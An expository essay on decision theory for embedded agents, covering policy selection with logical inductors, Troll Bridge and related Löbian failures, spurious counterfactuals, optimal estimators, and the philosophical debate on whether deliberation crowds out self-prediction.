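Exploration can be unpredictable to the agent's inductor and predictable to everyone else if the agent makes the choice using an early, less informed state of its market. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2017), worked out this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. It also addresses a difficulty that Garrabrant had raised separately.

In Garrabrant's example, the agent learns a random bit b before it chooses between the bills. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know b, but can work out what the agent would do in either case. Without the rescaling, the agent's payoff is

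A + b · 100 · Q(A = 5 | b = 0),

where Q is the predictor's probability. If exploration is left aside, an agent that takes the five when b = 0 and the ten when b = 1 gets 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. But when b = 0, the large reward isn't available, so the ten pays more. When b = 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. It takes the ten in both cases and gets 10. Before learning b, it would have wanted to commit itself to the other plan. UDT handles such cases by choosing a policy from the beliefs the agent had before it learned anything, but Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed starting beliefs to go back to.

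Policy selection uses an early market state instead. To make its decision on day n, the agent goes through these steps.

1. It runs the market only as far as day m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the prices of day m to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action. With a small probability it explores by picking a policy at random.
3. It runs the market on to day n and does what the policy prescribes.

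The agent bases its exploration on sentences that are true when the prices of day m make them unlikely, like those in the threshold rule. The market of day m can't predict them, so its estimates remain well defined. Anyone who can run the market a little further can predict them, and can respond to the policy before the agent acts. When not exploring, the agent chooses the policy p that maximises

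E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy for x is p).

The formula refers to an unspecified problem x because on day m the market may not yet trade sentences about a number as large as n. The list of policies has to grow over time, or it might never include the best one. But if it grows too quickly, the policy with the highest estimate will often be one the market has overestimated.

Demski applied this method to Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate the prediction before it chooses. An ordinary LIDT agent therefore knows what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes. The predictor has run the market only to some earlier day g(n), but that is enough for it to learn that agents of this kind take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent misses the prize because it can calculate more than the predictor.

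If f(n) is sufficiently small compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent has chosen. The market on day f(n) doesn't yet reflect the prediction, so it can represent the prediction as depending on the policy, and the agent commits to taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the best policy does so just over 95% of the time. Similarly, the agent refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail because no policy changes the probability of the disaster. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski thought NicerBot a plausible outcome, although it is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to it is to cooperate slightly less than always.

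He nevertheless called the method a "dirty trick", because nothing in it determines f. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, the market of day 20 chooses the policy for day 1,048,576. A function that grows more slowly lets the method handle weaker predictors, but leaves decisions to cruder beliefs for longer. When a reader suggested deciding as soon as the agent detects a problem of this kind, Demski answered that the market's first beliefs would be too poor to detect one.

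Another reader, Richard Ngo, proposed using a still earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that each added level protects better against knowing too much, but also puts a sillier decision-maker in charge. He thought the trade-off had no general solution, because choosing f well requires knowing in advance which information the agent should ignore.

### Why the same repair fails for proofs

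A proof-based agent has no obvious equivalent of the early market. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes a predictor that fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The predictor can assume that PA is consistent and has time T₁ to search for a proof. The agent uses only PA but has much more time.

If the agent stopped after a time much shorter than T₁, it could reason that taking one box would give the predictor a short proof to find, so that one box would yield $1,000,000. It wouldn't need to know that the predictor's proof system is sound. But an agent that always stops early can't use its extra time on problems where longer thought would help. The agent would like to stop early only in cases like this one, and for that it has to compare stopping now with continuing. It must be able to prove two things at the same stage of its search:

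- if it acts now, the predictor still has time to prove what it does;
- the predictor will not prove anything false in the time it has, so the agent can never get the money from both boxes.

The first requires an early stage and the second a late one. The commenter thought it very unlikely that any proof length satisfies both, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, but did not prove this. That theorem limits what can be shown in PA about the soundness of even short proofs without checking them. Checking what the predictor proves may therefore take the agent about as long as the predictor's own search.

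A logical inductor doesn't need such a guarantee, because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger proof system, up to a point. The commenter expected that there would usually be a period when the inductor's early market was accurate enough for good choices and still simple enough to predict.

### Early beliefs that can answer later questions

Letting an early market decide raises another difficulty, because later problems involve sentences that the market never priced. Appel, posting as Diffractor (2024), discussed this problem in *UDT1.01*, a sequence on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power. A later self that defers to an earlier one must be able to query the earlier self's beliefs, so that the earlier self can in effect think briefly about a new question and answer it.

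In the 2016 logical inductor, traders can consult the price of any sentence before betting on another, so nobody can calculate one price without calculating all of that day's prices. Each day's prices cover only a limited number of sentences, while the number of questions a later self might ask grows exponentially with the length of the questions.

Appel's solution in *UDT1.01* divides the market into infinitely many floors, with sentences of length n on floor n. A trader betting on floor n may consult only the prices of sentences of that length or shorter, on the same day or earlier. It can spend only money it brought up from the floor below or left on floor n the day before. A later agent can then work out the price the early market would have set for any sentence by solving finitely many finite problems, without looking at longer sentences.

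The early self is allowed to think about a question for a time proportional to the question's length. This is enough to understand a question about the trillionth digit of π, but not to calculate the digit. The limit matters if, for example, a weaker agent will cooperate only when it can see that a stronger agent is using quick, simple reasoning. Both can cooperate if the stronger agent defers to its early beliefs, but if it used all its power, it could simulate the weaker agent, see that the weaker agent was going to defect, and defect as well.

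The design allows large bets on unlimited numbers of sentences, but further technical obstacles remained when Appel tried to make the whole decision procedure behave sensibly, and he encouraged others to continue the work. According to the sequence's page, the eighth of ten planned parts will present an algorithm, but by December 2025 the page listed only the first five.

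## Why can the rule convince an agent that a safe action is disastrous?

A diagonal rule can leave an agent in a position where it would take some action only if the rule forced it to. The agent then treats whatever would go wrong in that case as a consequence of the action itself. It can become certain that a safe action would be disastrous, and so avoid it. Unlike the failures with predictors, this one comes from valid proofs about the agent's own code.

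### An action that is safe unless PA rules it out

Fallenstein constructed an example by changing the 5-and-10 problem. Action 2 always leads to a middling outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case taking it leads to the worst. If A₁ stands for "the agent takes action 1", the conditions are

best ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁ and worst ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁.

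If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent won't take the action it does take, so no agent gets the worst outcome. A program that returns action 1 without reasoning gets the best outcome, but modal UDT takes action 2.

Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each. Suppose it tries action 1 first for each outcome. The following argument works inside PA.

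1. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middling outcome, so the search ends there at the latest. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome or to the middling one.
2. Suppose PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
3. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. By step 1, PA then proves that action 1 leads to some better outcome too. No action has two outcomes, so PA proves that the agent does not take action 1.
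4. The agent has taken action 1 although PA proves that it won't, so it gets the worst outcome.
5. Therefore, if PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, action 1 does lead to it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

Since PA is sound, it proves nothing better about action 1, and the agent takes action 2.

Steps 3 and 5 together give A₁ → □¬A₁. The converse holds because modal UDT follows the chicken rule implicitly, so A₁ ↔ □¬A₁. This is the same equation that described taking the five, so its solution is again A₁ ↔ □⊥. The agent therefore takes action 1 in exactly those models of PA in which PA is inconsistent.

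The chicken rule ensures that there are models in which the agent takes action 1, but in all of them PA "proves" everything, including that the agent won't take it. This was harmless in the problem with the two banknotes, because taking the five pays $5 even in a model where PA is inconsistent. In Fallenstein's problem, the worst outcome occurs in exactly those models.

The optimality theorem for modal UDT does not rule this out, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. The proof applies only to the version of modal UDT that uses PA, but one could construct a similar problem for a version with stronger axioms. Every agent fails on some problem designed against it, so Fallenstein was not much troubled that modal UDT does too. Fallenstein worried more that the usual test for an action's consequences (PA proves the implication and does not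 refute the action) does not reveal the failure.

In a problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA cannot prove what either action leads to. The test then assigns no outcome, so a designer knows not to rely on the agent. In Fallenstein's problem, the test assigns exactly one outcome to each action, and action 1 gets the worst outcome. Modal UDT therefore counts as having chosen optimally.

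### Reasoning from an action back to its cause

Troll Bridge began as an objection to a different idea, Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. According to the conjecture, if PA proves "if φ then ψ", and either cannot prove "if φ then not ψ" or needs a far longer proof for it, then ψ is what would really happen if φ were true. This looks promising for the two banknotes, where the proof that taking the ten pays $10 is a line or two long.

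Eisenstat's 2015 post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10, but PA can prove that it pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has proved "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
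2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the agent gets 0.

PA cannot prove the opposite, that action 1 would yield something other than 0, because in a model where PA is inconsistent the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat accepted some doubt about what would happen in this imaginary case, but was surprised that any account of counterfactuals would give the less intuitive answer with certainty.

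The example also works when the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. The proof that action 1 yields 0 stays short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA also proves that action 1 yields 10, by a proof that traces the agent's computation, shows that it takes action 2, and derives that anything follows from its taking action 1. But that proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. Trusting the shorter of the two proofs therefore gives the wrong payoff for action 1.

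Eisenstat traced the mistake to the first step, which reasons from the action back to the proof search that caused it. This step is logically valid, but it is "causally backwards" as a way of working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Pearl's method rules this out by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, but nobody had an equivalent operation for logical facts.

### Troll Bridge, line by line

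Demski credits Eisenstat with the results in *Troll Bridge*, which retells the problem as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent's utility U is +10 for a safe crossing, 0 for taking the stream and −10 for an explosion. The agent searches for PA proofs that an action has a particular utility, and takes the action with the highest proven utility, choosing the stream if nothing beats it. Let C stand for "the agent crosses", and let B be the sentence "if C, then U = −10". The argument within PA runs as follows.

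1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose the agent crosses.
3. Given its code, the agent crosses only if PA proved a utility for crossing at least as good as the stream's. So PA proves either "if C, then U = 10" or "if C, then U = 0".
4. Both of these conflict with B, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. From a refutation of C, PA can prove "if C, then U = 10". It can verify that it has proved this, and it knows that the agent crosses when such a proof exists. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
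6. PA has proved C and its negation, so it is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Therefore, if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent now has proofs that crossing yields −10 and that wading through the stream yields 0, so it wades. The bridge would have held, because PA is consistent.

Demski left out step 5, which readers filled in. He also made the first two suppositions in the opposite order and applied Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that the theorem does not allow this. Even if PA proves that A implies "if φ is provable then φ", it may not prove that A implies φ. For example, if A is itself the sentence "if φ is provable then φ", the first implication is trivial, but PA cannot prove the second in general. The order above avoids this problem because no supposition remains when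 the theorem is applied to B.

Demski finds the agent's reasoning paradoxical, rather than its choice. The agent is certain that the bridge would explode, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One would expect it to be unable to tell what would happen on the bridge, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove its own consistency, and the agent acts only on proofs.

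Demski compares this with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the inconsistency of PA corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" and considers the resemblance more than superficial, because a proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows and working out what follows, as it would with an observation.

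One reader objected that the result depends on an arbitrary line of code. If the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proof, step 3 fails, because the agent might be crossing by default. Demski replied that the troll could be changed to blow up the bridge in that case too, though he had not checked the revised proof in detail. If it works, the agent no longer seems to think it controls the consistency of PA, but it still rejects crossing because crossing would show that it was being foolish. He added that it would be worrying enough if an agent's good sense depended on which default its designer happened to choose.

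### Why a tiny explosion is enough

An agent that only acts on proofs may be excused for staying off a bridge it can't prove safe. One that weighs probabilities should be able to take a small risk for a large gain. Demski's second version gives such an agent a zero rule, the form of the chicken rule for probabilities:

- if P(C) = 0, cross;
- if P(C) = 1, don't cross;
- otherwise choose the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

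The agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. The troll blows up the bridge if the first line is what makes the agent cross. B is again the sentence "if C, then U = −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. Either the first line made it cross, or crossing had the higher expected utility.
3. It can't be the second. The agent is certain of B, so if P(C) is positive, its expected utility given that it crosses is −10, which is worse than the 0 for the stream.
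4. So the first line made the agent cross, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent assigns crossing an expected utility of −10. Its beliefs are sound, so the first line never applies, and it doesn't cross.

The same proof works if an explosion has a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, because the proof uses this value only in step 3, where it just has to be lower than 0. The agent then gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

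An ordinary calculation would give a very different answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is faulty and the bridge will explode. Crossing should then be worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001,

or almost 9.9. The agent doesn't make this calculation because it conditions on crossing. It has proved that it crosses only when the zero rule makes it, so within its beliefs every possibility in which it crosses is one in which the bridge explodes. The 99% of possibilities in which its logic is sound are all possibilities in which it stays off the bridge, so they drop out of the conditional expectation. However small the chance of faulty logic, the expected utility of crossing is −0.000001.

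Demski regards this as an outright mistake. The agent has grounds to be unsure that it would cross for a good reason, but it should be able to weigh that doubt against the gain from crossing. Changing how it breaks ties does not help, because if it crosses when the expected utilities are equal, the troll can also blow up the bridge whenever there is a tie.

A commenter questioned whether the argument applies to agents with limited computing power. Such an agent might cross because it had not yet found the proof of B, and then step 3 fails. If "provable" means "found by this agent's search", step 3 works, but Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply to a finite search. Demski pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded agents, but conceded that it needs further assumptions because a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

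### The agent that crosses for years and then stops

In Demski's third version of the problem, the bridge explodes if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The troll punishes exploration because it is also a reason for crossing other than that crossing is a good idea. Without this change, an agent might refute the proof by exploring, since it would see the bridge hold after crossing a few times.

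The agent plays repeatedly. On a small fraction of rounds it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and otherwise it behaves much as before. Suppose it can prove that crossing on a particular round yields −10, but it crosses anyway. Crossing didn't look better, so either the agent was exploring or the zero rule applied. The bridge explodes in both cases, and Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. Exploring doesn't correct the belief, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring.

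Demski says that the same happens to an agent that explores and uses a logical inductor. It may cross for a long time, getting +10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then it finds the proof and never crosses again except to explore. *Troll Bridge* does not include a proof that this happens, but two years earlier Demski had sketched one for agents that let an early market choose their policy. In that sketch, the stream is worth 5, a safe crossing 10 and an explosion 0.

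1. Suppose that by day f(n), when the market chooses the policy for day n, there is a proof that crossing on day n yields 0.
2. If n is large enough, the market's prices respect this proof closely enough that the chosen policy does not cross.
3. So if the agent crosses on day n, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields 0 on every sufficiently late day.

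Policy selection doesn't help here as it did with predictors. If f grows more slowly, the market takes longer to find the proof, but it will still find it eventually as long as f keeps growing. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Christiano did not believe it. He thought that "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem both needed great care, and suggested working out what happens when a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favours crossing.

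Demski thought such a trader would be ruined immediately if the market's prices jumped to 100% whenever something was proved. If prices instead rose towards 100% quickly but not instantly, he could see how that difference might block the argument.

### A market that keeps crossing

Appel took up Christiano's question in *Passing Troll Bridge*, with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. The answer depends on the kind of market. If a sentence's price jumps to 100% as soon as it is proved, the agent probably refuses to cross. The inductor of the 2016 paper also appears able to fail, because a loophole lets a trader place unlimited bets on a proved sentence. If a proof of an explosion appeared, one small trader could use it to outweigh all the bets on a safe crossing. The agent would then cross only to explore, and the bridge really does explode when it explores.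 A proof of the explosion would thus make its own conclusion true, which is the condition Löb's theorem needs.

Appel's modified inductor removes that condition by limiting the number of shares a trader can buy or sell in a day to roughly what it could afford to lose, even when the bet is certain to pay. The result is technically not a logical inductor, because the price of a proved sentence approaches $1 too slowly, and a trader that keeps raising its bets on proved sentences can exploit the gap. But Appel found that every theorem in the 2016 paper can still be proved for the new market, because the traders in those proofs never place such large bets.

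The designer then adds an enforcing trader with a large starting budget. This trader waits until the market's expectation for staying has settled within 0.005 of the true value, 0.5. From then on, it buys contracts on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and it would spend its whole budget to keep the price from falling to 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing looks better than staying, so the agent crosses.

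Other traders can push the price down only by selling these contracts to the enforcer. Suppose the agent explores on 5% of days and crosses on half of them. Each contract the enforcer buys at 51 cents gains 49 cents on the 95% of days when the agent isn't exploring, loses 51 cents on 2.5% of days and is refunded on the rest. The average gain is

0.95 × 0.49 − 0.025 × 0.51 ≈ 0.45,

or about 45 cents a contract. The other traders lose what the enforcer gains.

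They could still win if a long run of explosions made them rich enough to place larger bets than the enforcer. Appel needed to show that this is very unlikely when the enforcer starts with enough money. Known results on gambler's ruin show that someone who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke, whatever their strategy. Appel did not prove the related result that a player at a disadvantage will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent, but was "extremely confident" of it.

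The argument also treats the agent's pseudorandom exploration as truly random, and assumes that news of explosions does not reach the market systematically sooner than news of safe crossings. If it did, the enforcer might pay for every loss promptly but wait almost forever for its winnings. The second assumption would hold if the agent observed each day's result immediately.

If all this holds, the agent always crosses once the enforcer starts trading, although exploration still sometimes gets it blown up. It would keep crossing even if it saw a proof that the bridge would explode, because the enforcer could outbid any trader who relied on the proof. This is also why the proof never appears, since PA can no longer show that a proof of the explosion would keep the agent off the bridge.

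Appel called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected a real solution to drop exploration altogether. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski raised a more general objection to agents that cross the bridge by letting their beliefs follow logic only loosely. If an agent's beliefs differ from what it has proved, anyone can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. By every ordinary standard for good beliefs, the agent should close that gap, but doing so makes its decisions much worse. Without a principle explaining why beliefs should stay loose in this case, the repair is an exception made to get the desired answer.

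### Whether the troll is playing fair

Before Demski published *Troll Bridge*, Appel had argued in *Musings on Exploration* that the problem is unfair. An agent learns what causes what by doing something only to see what happens, as scientists do in a randomised trial. If a troll blows up the bridge on exactly those occasions, the agent can't find out that the bridge is safe. Appel thought nobody should demand good performance on a problem that violates an assumption good performance depends on.

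In support, Appel went through the standard algorithms for the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Nearly all explore in some way that a troll could target. Some occasionally choose at random. Others add a bonus to an option for the information it would provide, and the troll could blow up the bridge whenever that bonus was large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge exploded whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual".

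Thompson sampling appears to have the same problem, although it at first seemed to be an exception because it has no separate exploration step. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. After a commenter noted that this still involves randomness, Appel agreed that a troll could punish crossing whenever crossing was not the highest-ranked action.

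Demski accepts that a troll can fool an ordinary reinforcement learner in this way, but argues that this is a different problem, because whether the learner crosses depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts with a high enough opinion of crossing, it crosses, the bridge holds, and its opinion is confirmed. The agents in Troll Bridge refuse to cross no matter how likely they initially think it is that PA is inconsistent. Demski would consider them perfectly reasonable if they refused only when they thought an inconsistency was likely.

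A troll could make every reinforcement learner fail by also punishing any crossing not supported by a record of safe crossings, since no learner could then build up such a record. But a learner would be right to avoid this bridge, because it would get blown up every time it tried to cross. Demski therefore adds a second test, which is that a real Troll Bridge must leave the sense that the agent could just cross safely. The original problem passes because the bridge would hold and the agent wrongly believes it wouldn't.

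Appel's criticism applies to the exploring agent, whose experiments the troll sabotages. It has less force against Fallenstein's agent, Eisenstat's agent and Demski's first two agents, which never experiment but still conclude that the safe action is disastrous. However, Appel's modified inductor weakens the claim that refusal is inevitable for agents that learn. That agent crosses only if its market starts with a rich enough enforcer, which is much like depending on a favourable prior. Refusal seems to be inevitable only for agents that let any proof settle what they believe.

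### Whether the agent is being sensible

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* saw nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning. In one reader's version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Each step is correct for an agent that crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. The same reader denied that the agent thinks it can control its own sanity. If someone would jump off a roof only after wrongly proving it wise, jumping does not make him insane, but he can infer from the jump that he already was.

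Demski first answered with an example from chess. A player sees that putting the queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice would fail. Demski thought one should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is foolish.

After a long exchange he gave up part of this. He accepted that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad, if there was some independent reason to think it bad. He still objected to circular reasoning in which the move looks bad only because mistakes would follow, and mistakes would follow only because the move is bad. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent reasons sensibly, since it would cross only if it had a certain proof, and it cannot consistently have that proof.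 The probabilistic agent's reasoning seemed to him plainly circular, because that agent can cross as a calculated risk and so has no prior reason to think crossing foolish.

Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but that the agent, while still deciding, should consider only what its action would cause. This repeats Eisenstat's diagnosis and leaves open how to tell causes from effects among logical facts.

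A ban on inferring the cause from the action might also forbid good reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. One reply in the discussion was that the agent doesn't need this argument. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem, without any premise about what the agent does.

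Demski concludes that designers face a problem whether they keep the chicken rule or abandon it. The rule is meant to block spurious proofs, but it allows another kind of self-fulfilling proof. Without the rule, spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, would return unless something else blocked them. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve, in which case designers would have to accept that their agents are vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

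## What single principle could lie behind both rules?

A designer who understood why diagonal rules work might also know when to leave them out. Research on decision theory offers three explanations, and a debate in philosophy suggests another:

- an agent can't make good estimates about something that almost never happens;
- an agent must defeat whatever predicts it in order to find out what it controls;
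- nobody can be certain of a choice while still making it;
- the rule is a commitment, and it pays off in cases where the agent doesn't have to carry it out.

A good explanation would imply both the chicken rule and exploration. It would also account for their failures with predictors and trolls, and a designer could tell from it when not to use the rules.

### Rare conditions give poor estimates

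Appel argued that an agent's estimates get worse as an action becomes less likely. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, proved the theorem behind this argument while studying fast programs that guess answers they have no time to calculate. In Kosoy's example, someone sees a car with the number plate 7614829 and wonders whether the number is prime. They can't factor it in their head, but they can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. A standard result on how common primes are then gives a probability of about 22%. (In fact 7614829 = 271 × 28,099.)

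Roughly, such an estimator is optimal if no other fast program can find a pattern in its errors larger than some small amount e. Suppose an agent has optimal estimators for the probability that it takes the ten, and for its utility counted as zero whenever it doesn't take the ten. Dividing the utility estimate by the probability estimate gives the expected utility conditional on taking the ten. Kosoy proved that this ratio, kept within the range of possible utilities, is also optimal, but the allowance for error grows from e to

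e / p,

where p is the probability that the agent takes the ten.

Kosoy proved a related bound for calibration. If an estimator gives answers between 70% and 80% in a fraction p of all cases, the true frequency in those cases lies within √(e/p) of that range. The table shows both bounds for e = 0.0001 and quantities between 0 and 1.

| p | Error allowed in a conditional estimate, e/p | Margin for calibration, √(e/p) |
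|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the bounds allow any answer. Kosoy's results concern how errors shrink in the long run, so these figures only illustrate how the bounds depend on p. An estimate about a rare action may still be right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Kosoy also proved a converse, which helps explain why such errors last. Multiplying a conditional estimate by p gives the unconditional estimate and reduces an error of e/p to e. If an agent takes the ten once in 10,000 decisions and is wrong about the ten's value by one unit, its average error is only 0.0001. A learner that aims to be accurate on average gains almost nothing by correcting this error.

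The agent therefore needs to explore. When e = 0.0001, it must take each action at least 1% of the time to keep the error below 0.01. It can explore less as its estimators improve, as long as e/p keeps falling.

The chicken rule corresponds to the case where p is zero. If the estimated probability of an action is 0, then by Kosoy's theorem the conditional estimate is at least as high as any possible utility. An agent that chose by these estimates would therefore, like modal UDT, take an action it had ruled out, unless another looked equally good.

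A similar requirement appears in work on AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner that considers every environment a program could generate and favours the simpler ones. AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions along with everything else and evaluates an action by conditioning on it. This calculation makes sense only if every history has a positive probability. Joint AIXI's predictor meets this requirement from the start, so joint AIXI needs no rule that makes it take unlikely actions.

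However, positive probabilities don't guarantee good predictions. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards tends to 0. An adversary picks these sequences, which no program could generate, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself. They also show that rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that they meant joint AIXI to illustrate such failures, not to solve them. The failure they prove involves actions the agent takes, so it isn't evidence that estimates for untaken actions go wrong.

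A lack of support can't explain why the two rules fail. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent had plenty of experience with both bills and its estimates were accurate, but it still lost most of its possible income. In Troll Bridge, PA has models in which the agent crosses, but PA is inconsistent in all of them. These models support an estimate, but they are a misleading sample.

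The principle gives some guidance on when to leave the rules out. An agent that has good evidence from elsewhere, such as a proof of the payoff, needn't take the action to find out. But the principle covers only how good an estimate is, not the harm that improving it could do. *Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that no agent should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards near the ground and overwriting its own source code with random bits. In *Desiderata for decision theory*, Benson-Tilsen wants an agent to avoid both spurious counterfactuals and dangerous exploration, but notes that these requirements seem to conflict directly.

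### Cutting the links to one's predictors

A comment under the 2017 post on predictable exploration offers an explanation based on what can predict the agent, though the commenter warned that these thoughts were probably very confused. An agent can calculate some fact X and let its action depend on the answer, which the commenter calls forming a logical link. NicerBot, for example, links its action to its estimate of the other player's action. If the agent instead acts to make X false or unlikely, it cuts the link.

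On this view, the chicken rule and exploration break every link they can between the agent's action and other things, and the agent concludes that its action causes whatever still varies with it. With the two banknotes, the agent correctly treats the payoff as under its control, but not the price of "A = 5". The threshold rule prevents that price from tracking the agent's choice from day to day, but taking the five always pays 5 and taking the ten always pays 10, however hard the agent is to predict.

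This explanation covers all three rules, because the chicken rule cuts links to proofs, the threshold rule cuts links to prices, and random exploration cuts links to any predictor that can't foresee the coin flip.

It also explains many of the failures, because some of the links are useful. The commenter's examples are a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the troll in Troll Bridge. In both cases, the agent would benefit if others could predict it with a short piece of abstract reasoning. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with the agent's own inductor as predictor, exploration separates the action from the prediction, and the agent then ignores the prediction.

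Other failures occur because something can correlate with the agent's action without being caused by it. In XOR Blackmail, exploration can't remove the correlation between refusing and the disaster, because the researcher foresees the exploration too. The agent therefore treats the disaster as a result of refusing.

Some links are worth cutting, as in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose opponent can predict them always loses. The commenter therefore proposed that an agent should predictably choose a policy that forms useful links and cuts harmful ones. In matching pennies, this could be a policy of acting unpredictably.

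This specifies when not to use the rules, but following it requires the agent to know what would happen under each pattern of links. As with predictable exploration, the agent has no sound basis for evaluating policies that it can foresee it won't choose. Someone replying to the comment suggested using the chicken rule again to choose between policies. They conceded that this would probably bring back versions of the same problems at the higher level, but suggested that repeating the process as many times as the agent's resources allow might be the best anyone can do.

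### Choosing while predicting one's choice

Philosophers have long debated whether someone who is still deciding what to do can assign a probability to what they will do. The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" summarises the view that they can't. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, names Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi as defenders of this view and Joyce and Hájek as opponents.

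Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out two of Spohn and Levi's arguments. One relies on the idea that a person's probability for an event is the rate at which they would bet on it. Suppose a person choosing between the two banknotes can buy a ticket that pays $20 if they take the five. If they buy it for x dollars and take the five, they have 5 + 20 − x dollars. If they ignore the ticket and take the ten, they have $10. They should therefore buy the ticket at any price below $15, which seems to imply a probability of 15/20, or 75%. But if the ticket pays $100, they should buy it at any price below $95, which implies 95%. The betting rate depends on the payoffs and not on how likely the person thought they were to take the five, so it can't measure a probability.

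The other argument is that these probabilities would be useless. People choose between options by what the options are worth, so it doesn't help them to know how likely they are to choose each one.

Rabinowicz challenged both arguments, and Levi disagreed with him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. As Levi describes the dispute, Rabinowicz thought that nobody had made a compelling case for the thesis, and that even if it were true, it would not matter to rational choice and game theory in the way some of its defenders claim.

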